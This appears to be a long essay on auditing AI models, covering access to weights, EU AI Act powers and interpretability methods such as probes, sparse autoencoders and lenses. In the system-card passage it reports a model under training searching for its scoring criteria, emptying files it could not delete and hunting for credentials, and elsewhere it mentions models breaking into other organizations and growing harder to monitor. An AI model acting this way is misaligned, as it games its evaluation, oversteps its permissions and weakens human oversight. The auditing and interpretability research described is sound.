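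Weights can leak without anyone copying the file. Casper and colleagues warn about tools that return each weight multiplied by the activation it acts on. In Network A, the second hidden unit has an activation of 1 for the input (1, 1) and contributes −2 to the output. Dividing the contribution by the activation gives the weight, −2. With stolen weights, a competitor could run the model for free, and a criminal could remove its safeguards.

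Training data may include personal information, so privacy is a reason to protect it. But Goyal and colleagues point out that people can extract training data, copy a model's abilities and get past its safeguards through an ordinary paid interface. A company that sells access to the public has already accepted part of the risk it gives as a reason to refuse access to auditors.

Auditors still pose a risk. Charnock and colleagues mention that evaluators sometimes use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and a malicious one could use it to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies could also carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk of this, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

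### Inspecting a model without taking a copy

An auditor can do nearly everything described above without having a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for an arrangement in which the auditor sends instructions to the company's servers, which run them on the real model and return only the results. In their comparison of techniques, this arrangement permits gradient attacks, work on activations and fine-tuning. It doesn't allow the auditor to copy the parameters, and it doesn't include outside-the-box information. In a variant, the auditor develops tests with complete access to a mock model and mock data, then submits the tests for the company to run on the real model and data.

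Remote access creates a problem of trust, because the activations come from the company's own machines. Goyal and colleagues think many layers of activations are harder to fake than a single answer, but catching a fake takes a capable detector and many samples. Cryptographic methods may eventually help, but Charnock and colleagues judge that they must first become more efficient and easier to operate. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

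The alternative is to bring the auditor to the model. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. An AI company can provide a secure room, temporary accounts and supervised machines, and can require visitors to sign non-disclosure agreements like those its employees sign.

Companies began to do this on a larger scale in the fall of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying models during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI decides what they can access but has agreed to let them explain the limits publicly. Mowshowitz's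 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

The terms of an evaluator's visit can matter more than physical access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they could pursue seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has over 100 signatories, asks evaluators to disclose what access they had. Without that disclosure, readers can't tell whether an evaluator looked and found nothing or lacked the access to find anything.

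### What the law lets an overseer demand

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Some give officials access to a system, and others give users or affected people an explanation. The table covers the main ones.

| Provision | Who benefits | What they can expect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 74 (access) | National market surveillance authorities | Documentation and training, validation and test data for high-risk systems; source code if other checks prove insufficient | In practice, with the high-risk requirements |
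| Article 92 (access) | The European Commission's AI Office | Access to general-purpose models, including source code | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 13 (explanation) | Organizations that use a high-risk system | Instructions, and enough transparency to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14 (explanation) | People who supervise a high-risk system | A design that lets them understand its limits, override it and stop it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
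| Article 86 (explanation) | People whom a decision seriously affects | An account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear before 2 December 2027 |

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 set the later dates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The 2027 date covers the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the 2028 date covers AI in regulated products. Article 74 lets an authority see source code only to check requirements that now start on those dates, so this power has little use until then. The start date of Article 86 is debatable because the article is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, but it too concerns Annex III systems.

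Article 92 (reproduced at *artificialintelligenceact.eu*) gives the strongest right of access. It lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested is not enough to judge the provider's compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model runs, which appears to cover reading and changing activations. The Commission can also ask for everything an employee can reach, and can have the provider switch off logs that would track its inspection. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that a provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

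None of this obliges anyone to say how the weights produce an output, and neither do the rights to an explanation. Under Article 86, a bank could tell an applicant that a system scored the application, that low income weighed heavily, and that a loan officer relied on the score. It might be able to say all this without anyone understanding how the network computed the score.

In February 2025, in a data protection case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company does not explain an automated decision merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step. The person must receive an explanation they can understand. A company can therefore satisfy a right of access without satisfying a right to an explanation, and vice versa.

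The AI Office has used its new powers mainly to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By October it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins at other organizations, after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions in November, including some about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It also covers an open letter urging the Commission to move from information requests to evaluations, which suggests that the Commission had not yet used Article 92.

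A dispute over scope could limit that article. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts the testing incidents beyond the AI Office's reach. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still cover models that a company never releases. The answer will decide whether the office can get access to a model's internals while the model is still in the lab, when the company's own staff are often best placed to inspect it.

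Under a voluntary EU code of practice, companies should also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues found "appropriate" too vague and proposed three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Time is often scarcer than access or information. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

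American law requires less. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but defines them so narrowly that, according to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger the requirement. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and proposed federal legislation would require audits of leading AI companies. In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 lets the data protection regulator inspect an organization's premises, documents and equipment, but only to check how it handles personal data.

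### Is secrecy passing for mystery?

Some critics think companies benefit from confusion between what they can't explain and what they won't disclose. *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message*, an online post, summarizes a 2026 talk in which the scholar Alondra Nelson argued that the industry seems to blur the two intentionally. Her examples of withheld knowledge include unpublished research, internal monitoring logs and results from red-teaming (testers' attempts to make a model misbehave). *On reading and interpreting black box deep neural networks* (Dobson, 2023) observes that people use "black box" both for models that are too complex to understand and for models they aren't allowed to see. Dobson adds that the term lets companies disown their part in building and training the models.

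The test of the imaginary copy supports much of this criticism. Logs and red-team results are documents that an overseer could read if given them. The limits on the OpenAI investigation were also a problem of access, since they came from an agreement and not from the complexity of neural networks. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds decisions to the list, such as what a company counts as safe and when it stops testing. The people who made those decisions could be asked to account for them.

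It is harder to establish that companies do this on purpose. The examples show that they withhold information, but not that they claim nobody knows the answer in order to do so. Anthropic, for example, openly gives other reasons for withholding information, saying that some could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Better evidence would be a case in which a company said that nobody knew the answer while its own files contained it, but the post doesn't describe one.

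Nelson's contrast also fits trained networks badly. As the post presents it, some uncertainties are random and fundamentally unknowable, while enough resources and attention would resolve others. A network's arithmetic isn't random in that sense, since anyone with the weights can repeat it. But researchers with ample resources have so far explained only parts of what large models do, and nobody knows how much more they could explain with additional money and attention.

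Companies can fairly reply that full disclosure would still leave the network unexplained, since even Anthropic finds Claude's strategies inscrutable. But that is no reason to withhold a monitoring log, and only a weak reason to withhold weights, because outsiders can't help explain a network they can't access. Dobson expects the "black box" label to fall out of use as methods of examination improve. Until then, when a company tells an overseer that nobody knows how its model does something, the overseer can ask for records of the company's attempts to find out.

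## Reading out the weights and activations

An auditor with white-box access can begin by making a memory dump, which is a complete copy of a network's weights, its activations on some input, or both. The auditor copies the file of weights along with a description of the architecture, since a bare list of numbers doesn't show which of them are biases. The auditor then chooses inputs that bear on the question, runs the network on each one, and saves the activations at named points. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for tools for one of its open models, gives "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre" as one such name. It refers to the residual stream just before block 8. The residual stream is the running total that each block of a transformer adds to. The choice of inputs needs care because activations exist only for inputs that someone has run.

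A person can read the complete weights of Networks A and B, the two small exclusive-or networks, at sight:

| Hidden unit | Input weights | Bias | Output weight | What the unit does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 (Network A) | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | Adds the inputs |
| h2 (Network A) | 1, 1 | −1 | −2 | Measures how far their sum exceeds 1 |
| g1 (Network B) | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | Measures how far x1 exceeds x2 |
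| g2 (Network B) | −1, 1 | 0 | 1 | Measures how far x2 exceeds x1 |

Network A therefore outputs the sum of the inputs minus twice any amount by which that sum exceeds 1, and Network B outputs the absolute difference between the inputs. The activations in the earlier table of the four inputs are consistent with this reading.

A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a phone. Reading the weights at one per second without a break would take a person about 222 years. According to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 activations per token. Saving these activations at every layer takes about 295 kilobytes per token, so after about 54,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, they take up more space than the model's weights. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that building tools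 for reading the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, involved storing about 110 petabytes of data.

### Why the numbers are hard to interpret

Many different files can describe the same network. Swapping the two hidden units of Network A, along with their weights, changes the list from 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0 to 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 0, −2, 1, 0, but each unit still computes the same thing. Ten units can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. For the 2,048 hidden units in a feedforward layer of the original transformer, the number of orders has 5,895 digits. A unit's position in the file therefore gives no information about its function.

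The size of a weight can also be misleading about its importance. Rescaling Network A's second hidden unit by any positive factor leaves the output unchanged, as it did with a factor of 2 in the sealed-box example. With a factor of 1,000, that unit has input weights of 1,000 and an output weight of −0.002. Someone who sorted the weights by size would dismiss the output weight as negligible, although the network fails without it.

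This limits what a regulator can learn by comparing last month's weights with this month's. Matching weights mean the network is unchanged, but networks with different weights may still compute exactly the same function.

Many units in large networks have no single recognizable function, which makes reordering and rescaling more than a nuisance. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, notes that artificial neurons tend to be "polysemantic": they respond to odd combinations of things or to patterns a person can't name. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the activations instead of its own neuron.

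Two activations are enough to show the geometry. Suppose a network has to keep track of three features: whether the text is in French, whether it contains a phone number, and whether it mentions chess. It can represent each one as a pair of activations, with the three pairs pointing 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0)

phone number = (−0.5, 0.87)

chess = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, a later unit multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's pair and adds the products. If only French is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, which leaves 1, 0 and 0, so the network has recovered the right one of three features stored in two numbers.

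The method works poorly when features occur together. French text with a phone number gives (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network detects the right features but at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out to (0, 0), the same activations as when none is present. Superposition therefore works well only for features that seldom occur together. Superposition also makes single neurons confusing to read. The first activation goes up for French and down for both phone numbers and chess, so an auditor who studied it alone would find that it responds to three unrelated things.

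Features can overlap much less in longer lists of activations. Two directions chosen at random among 4,096 activations typically overlap by about 1/64, compared with 0.5 for the three features above. A network can therefore store many more than 4,096 features with little interference. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large networks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger one whose parts are untangled.

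### Is size to blame?

Anders Søgaard asked which properties of deep networks are enough to make them opaque. He considered five that other writers had blamed: networks are large, they use continuous values, they are nonlinear, their hidden units have no assigned meaning ("instrumentality"), and training adjusts them a little at a time on examples in a particular order ("incrementality").

He tests each of these properties by adding it to a model that people already find transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. He starts with small decision trees and Naive Bayes classifiers, which can score a text by combining a separate probability for each word. He applies the test separately to inference-opacity, which concerns a model's outputs, and training-opacity, which concerns the origin of its parameters.

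| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No | Nobody can keep a million probabilities in mind, but anyone can recompute one of them from the data |
| Continuous values | No | No | Naive Bayes uses probabilities, and a small version is easy to follow |
| Nonlinearity | No | No | Small decision trees are nonlinear, and ReLU resembles a tax that starts above a threshold |
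| No assigned meaning | No | No | A decision tree could use mass, a product of volume and density, and stay readable |
| Training in small steps | No | Yes | Even two weights can depend on the order of millions of examples |

Film reviews illustrate the effect of size. In a 50-word review, a reader can see why four positive words outweigh two negative ones. In a long enough review, the rule is the same, but the explanation involves more words than anyone can hold in memory. Søgaard suggests that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits he cannot prove that size is the only cause. Networks A and B fit his suggestion. Both are nonlinear and their files don't assign meanings to hidden units, yet anyone can work out what they do.

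Kieval thinks the number of parameters is only part of the problem. A linear statistical model can also have too many terms to take in at once, but each coefficient stands for something definite, such as how much predicted blood pressure rises with each year of age. A network's weights have no such connection to the world. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, reports a related distinction by the philosopher John Zerilli, who calls a model "fathomable" if a person can grasp it as a whole and "intelligible" if a person can decipher its parts. A huge linear model may be intelligible but not fathomable, whereas a deep network is neither. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, adds that the evidence doesn't justify a general belief that hidden units and weights stand for individual aspects of what the network models.

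Søgaard answers that a hidden unit becomes hard to interpret when it combines many inputs in a complicated way, so the difficulty again comes from size. He also points out that engineers can translate a network into a decision tree. If networks are unintelligible in principle, so are decision trees, which are generally considered readable.

His argument that size is sufficient is convincing, but the test adds each property to a small model, so it cannot detect a property that makes only large models harder to understand. Consider a linear model and a deep network with a million weights each. Nobody can hold either in mind, but an auditor who wants to know how the linear model treats age can look up one coefficient, while the network has no corresponding weight. The lack of meaning in individual weights probably makes large models harder to read, even if it doesn't make small ones opaque.

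The two diagnoses also suggest different remedies. If size is the problem, people need a shorter description, though Søgaard expects any shortening to make it less faithful to what the network does. Deleting weights isn't enough, because a network of a million weights that loses 95% of them still has 50,000. If missing meaning is the problem, people need better units to read, even if there are many of them. Most current methods are attempts to find such units.

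### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property off a network's activations. The investigator collects inputs that have the property and inputs that don't, dumps the activations at one layer, and fits a weighted sum:

score = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wn·an + b

A positive score means that the property is present. Only the probe's weights change during this training, so the network stays as it was.

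A probe on Network A's hidden layer can detect whether both inputs are 1 by using the score h2 − 0.5. No probe can do this for Network B, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same activations in its hidden layer. A probe on Network B can instead detect whether the first input is the only 1, using the score g1 − 0.5, which no probe can do for Network A.

A probe can find a property that has no neuron of its own. In the superposition example, subtracting 0.25 from the reading for French gives a probe that is right for seven of the eight possible combinations of features. It fails only when all three features are present and cancel out.

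Probes can find only properties that someone thought to label, and a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Suppose Network A had a third hidden unit that copied x1 and had an output weight of 0. A probe could read x1 from that unit perfectly, although the unit would have no effect on the network's output. Probes can also fail on new kinds of input. Goyal and colleagues, for example, tested lie detectors that failed on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

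### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders remove the need to choose properties in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations for one token, the standard version computes:

f = ReLU(E·x + e)

x̂ = D·f + d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + … + fm)

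Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights E and D and the biases e and d. The first term of the loss measures how badly the features reconstruct the original activations. The second term penalizes using many features or strong ones, and λ determines how heavily.

In the example with the three superposed features, a phone number gives the activations (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with the French, phone number and chess directions can reconstruct them exactly with one feature at a strength of 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary with separate entries for increases and decreases in each activation can also reconstruct them exactly, but it needs two features at strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37·λ. The penalty therefore makes training favor the dictionary that matches the underlying features.

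The penalty also makes feature strengths too low. Lowering a strength from 1 to s adds (1 − s)² to the error but reduces the penalty by λ(1 − s), so the total is lowest at s = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.1, the strength is 5% too low. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the original design had trouble both detecting which features were present and estimating their strength, and changed the activation function to improve the balance between the two. Another solution, used in *Qwen-Scope*, is to keep only the 50 or 100 strongest features for each token and set the rest to 0.

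The training data come from a dump of the model's activations. According to *DLM-Scope* (2026), each token position counts as one example, so eight texts of 2,048 tokens provide 16,384 examples. After training, researchers look at the passages where a feature is strongest and write a label for it, or have a language model do so.

Choosing the size of the dictionary involves more judgment. Several features have to share an entry if the dictionary is too small, and one feature may split into narrower ones if it is too large. For example, a feature for French text may split into one for French news and another for French recipes. Nobody knows the correct number of features for a large model, so the number researchers report depends partly on their settings. For Qwen3-8B, *Qwen-Scope* uses about 64,000 features per layer, 16 times the number of activations. An autoencoder of that width has over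 500 million weights, so the autoencoders for all 36 layers have about 19 billion in total, more than twice as many as Qwen3-8B itself.

An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations accurately without learning meaningful features. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in language models, used autoencoders to expand 3,584 activations of a 7-billion-parameter model into 114,688 features. On one English task, about 288 features were active at a time, and they accounted for 99.96% of the variation in the activations. But each autoencoder learned from only 300,000 to 420,000 tokens, or about three per feature, so there is little evidence that most of the features would mean anything on other text.

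Researchers can check features more directly on data they have made themselves, because they know the right answers. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes such a test, scored with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. A probe trained on the correct labels scored 0.97. Anthropic's model Claude, left to redesign an autoencoder overnight, raised the autoencoder's score from 0.88 to 0.95, and within another day the autoencoder matched the probe. An autoencoder can therefore do as well as a labeled probe on artificial data, where the features are known to exist.

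### Features in large models

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted interpretable features from a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). The following year, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. By the end of 2025, *Gemma Scope 2* had autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, and training all the tools involved over a trillion parameters.

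Developers now use features while training frontier models. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic describes picking features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and awareness of being tested. It regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged those in which one of these features was stronger than the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model being trained was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying cases. In one, a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" became active while the model being trained searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on.

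The labels need to be read cautiously. When the model lacked the tool to delete some files, it emptied them instead, and a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The label summarizes the kind of text in which that feature is usually strong, and is not evidence that the model felt guilty.

A feature's label is at best a guess about its role, and it can also suggest the wrong effect. Anthropic's researchers examined an episode in which the model searched for login credentials. When they strengthened a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code", the model often stopped and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model then went about the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate increase made bad behavior more common and a larger one made it rarer. The researchers also had trouble tracing changes in behavior during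 training to particular features, whose effects often shifted as training went on.

The number of feature activations is another difficulty. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson write that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of them, many about syntax or particular words. They averaged the residual stream over each whole turn and trained an autoencoder on the averages. For a turn of 1,000 tokens with 100 active features per token, this reduces 100,000 activations to 100.

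In one test conversation, a chatbot wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned arithmetic and digits, while the strongest averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge rated the averaged features as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time with the averaged features, compared with 95% with the ordinary ones. An overseer looking for an exact phrase would still need the longer readout of ordinary features.

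### Decomposing the weights

Features describe what a network represents, but not which weights produce or use those representations. Researchers can connect features into attribution graphs, which map how the features influence one another on a given input, but these graphs don't explain the weights. Weight decomposition splits the weights into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes another.

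The first-layer weights of Networks A and B can each be written as a single piece of this kind:

A: (1, 1; 1, 1) reads x1 + x2 and writes it to both hidden units

B: (1, −1; −1, 1) reads x1 − x2 and writes it to g1, and its negative to g2

We can now see from one piece of each network that Network A adds its inputs and Network B compares its inputs, without going through the hidden units separately.

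Singular value decomposition is a standard way to split any matrix of weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) explains that it works on only one layer at a time and cannot separate mechanisms that are in superposition. The paper proposes a trained decomposition instead. In its successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the pieces have to add up to the original weights, each piece should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any input.

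In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. A helper network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token. The method then weakens or removes the pieces rated unnecessary, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the output most, and trains the decomposition to keep that change as small as possible. The worst-case combinations matter because two pieces may cancel each other out. Removing both would change nothing, so a simpler test would classify them as unnecessary, even though removing either one alone would alter the output.

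The decomposition had about 10,000 working pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. Many were active on recognizable kinds of text, and the researchers used what they learned to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. The description is still incomplete. With only the necessary pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. Some of the supposedly unnecessary pieces evidently matter, because a search for damaging combinations of them disturbed the output moderately after 20 steps and about 30 times as much after 160.

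Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried to extend weight decomposition to larger models by tying each piece of the weights to an activation feature. A single sparse code must both reconstruct the activations and determine which pieces are active. The method checks the result at the output of the weight matrix rather than at the network's final output.

Cao and colleagues tested it by showing a language model four examples on which a piece was active, plus one from a different piece, and asking it to pick out the odd one. On a matrix from the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, their method scored 0.62, while Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 0.20, the same as guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which was designed to decompose a whole model at once. Cao and colleagues also took only one matrix from each model. The largest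 model, Qwen3-8B, has about 250, so a full account of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights is still far off.

### Networks trained to be sparse

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained networks that would be easier to read. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to 0, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task. At equal performance, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense ones.

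One task was to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only nine connections. One neuron is positive for either type of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to check them all.

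Another circuit, which closes nested lists, led to a prediction that would have been hard to make from outputs alone. The network estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. More text should therefore dilute the signal and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, and few other interpretations of a network's internals have passed such a direct test. The same lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

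Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely to reach the frontier. Even on such easy tasks, a researcher needed about a day to interpret a circuit. As a partial workaround, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A sparse model may therefore help to explain a narrow behavior of a dense one, but the researchers call these results preliminary.

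A sparse network isn't fully readable either. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights to 0 and recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed. They then had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. They counted a weight as explained if restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least three quarters of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply undid at most a quarter. The rule also had to hold up on new text.

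By this standard they could explain 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in a sparse model trained on children's stories. The figure was 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as the story model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no short description, although the explained share rose to about a quarter among those that affected predictions most.

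Comparing the two story models cannot show whether opacity comes from a model's size or from weights that lack meaning, because the models differ in both. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are 0, so it has far fewer nonzero weights than the dense model, and those weights are also more meaningful.

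## Stepping through one computation

A readout of a network's weights and activations shows what the network contains, but to learn how the network produced a particular answer, an auditor has to follow a single forward pass. Programmers do something similar with a debugger, which runs a program step by step. Each of a debugger's main operations has a counterpart for networks.

| In a debugger | In a network |
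|---|---|
| Set a breakpoint, where the program will pause | Attach a "hook", a piece of code that runs when the forward pass reaches a chosen layer |
| Inspect a variable | Read the layer's activations |
| Change the variable | Overwrite an activation, often with its value from another run (patching) |
| Resume the program | Run the remaining layers and look at the output |

An ordinary debugger works on a neural network because a program runs the network. In *Walking neural networks with ChatGPT*, Schulman used Python's debugger to view the weights of a small network that estimates square roots. Another of his networks had no hidden layer and learned from noisy data based on the line y = 2.3x + 1.4. After training, its weight was about 2.27 and its bias about 1.38. He could read the formula from these two values only because the network had no other parameters.

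In some ways a network is easier to debug than other software. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that investigators can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point. In a program that depends on a clock or on another machine, a failure may be impossible to reproduce exactly.

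The similarity does not extend to names and specifications. A programmer who pauses a payroll program might find a variable called "tax_due" with the value −40. The programmer can tell from the name what the number is for, and from the tax rules that it is wrong. An auditor who pauses a language model at block 8 finds 4,096 unnamed numbers for each token. Most of the quantities that matter are not single activations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. No document states what block 8 ought to compute either, so the auditor cannot recognize a faulty value by looking at it.

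### Tracing and patching Network A

Network A, the small exclusive-or network, has few enough steps to follow completely. For the input (1, 1), h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and y is 2 − 2·1 = 0. This log is correct, but it is open to Creel's objection that tracing steps does not show how they combine. Patching helps show how they combine. On the input (1, 0), h2 is 0. If we copy that 0 into the run on (1, 1) and leave h1 at 2, the output becomes 2 − 2·0 = 2. Without h2, the network returns the sum of its inputs, so h2 cancels the sum when both inputs are on.

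Patching h1 instead, from 2 to 1, its value on (1, 0), gives 1 − 2·1 = −1, so the two units affect the output in opposite directions. Patching both at once gives 1, but this is just the network's output for (1, 0) and doesn't show what either unit contributes. A patch is informative only if it replaces part of the state and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Reading intermediate layers as word predictions

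In a language model, the first difficulty is to make sense of a paused layer. The residual stream offers a shortcut. An investigator can take the model's last set of weights, W, which turns the final list of activations into a score (a "logit") for each token, and apply it to the list at any earlier layer:

final scores = W · norm(h + all later updates)

logit lens = W · norm(h)

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, and "norm" is a standard rescaling step. The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if every later block added nothing. We can do the same with Network A by treating its output as a running total, which is 2 after h1's contribution and 0 after h2's.

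The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, using the 48-layer version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and later ones refined the guess. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, some layers favored "oreceptor" before the model settled on "oregressive". In another text, which repeated a phrase ending in "plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma". The repetition was plain from the input, but the word became the top guess only in the very last layers. Nostalgebraist cautions that activations probably also hold information that doesn't show up as word predictions.

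The logit lens works badly on many other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens also systematically favors some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits, while the final predictions of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by 0.0068 bits. One cause is that layers can represent the same information in different coordinates, and W fits only the coordinates of the last layer.

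Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned translation for each layer:

tuned lens = W · norm(A·h + b)

Training adjusts A and b until the reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible, and leaves the model unchanged. The tuned lens was less biased and predicted text better than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. When Belrose and colleagues removed the directions in the activations that most affected the lens's output, the model's output tended to change a lot too, so the lens was reading information that the model uses. However, training the lens to match the final prediction may hide intermediate steps. If a layer represents "Texas" as a step towards "Austin", the lens may produce "Austin" instead.

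A newer method avoids training on the final answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens. For each layer it calculates how a small change in the residual stream would alter the last layer, at the same token and at every later one, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

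Jacobian lens = W · norm(J·h)

The average also covers later tokens, so the reading includes words the model might produce eventually, not only the next one. Anthropic reports that when Claude works on a multi-step math problem, the intermediate results appear in the readings in the right order, and that when it reads code with a bug nobody has mentioned, "ERROR" appears. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that we should expect this because the residual stream is a bottleneck between layers, so a result that later layers use has to be somewhere in it.

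The readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and the basic method covers only concepts that a single token can express. As with a linear probe, a reading also doesn't prove that the model uses the information it reveals. The paper's experiments therefore include a kind of patching that swaps the strengths of two words in the activations, leaves the rest unchanged, and resumes the run.

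### Choosing what to patch and what to measure

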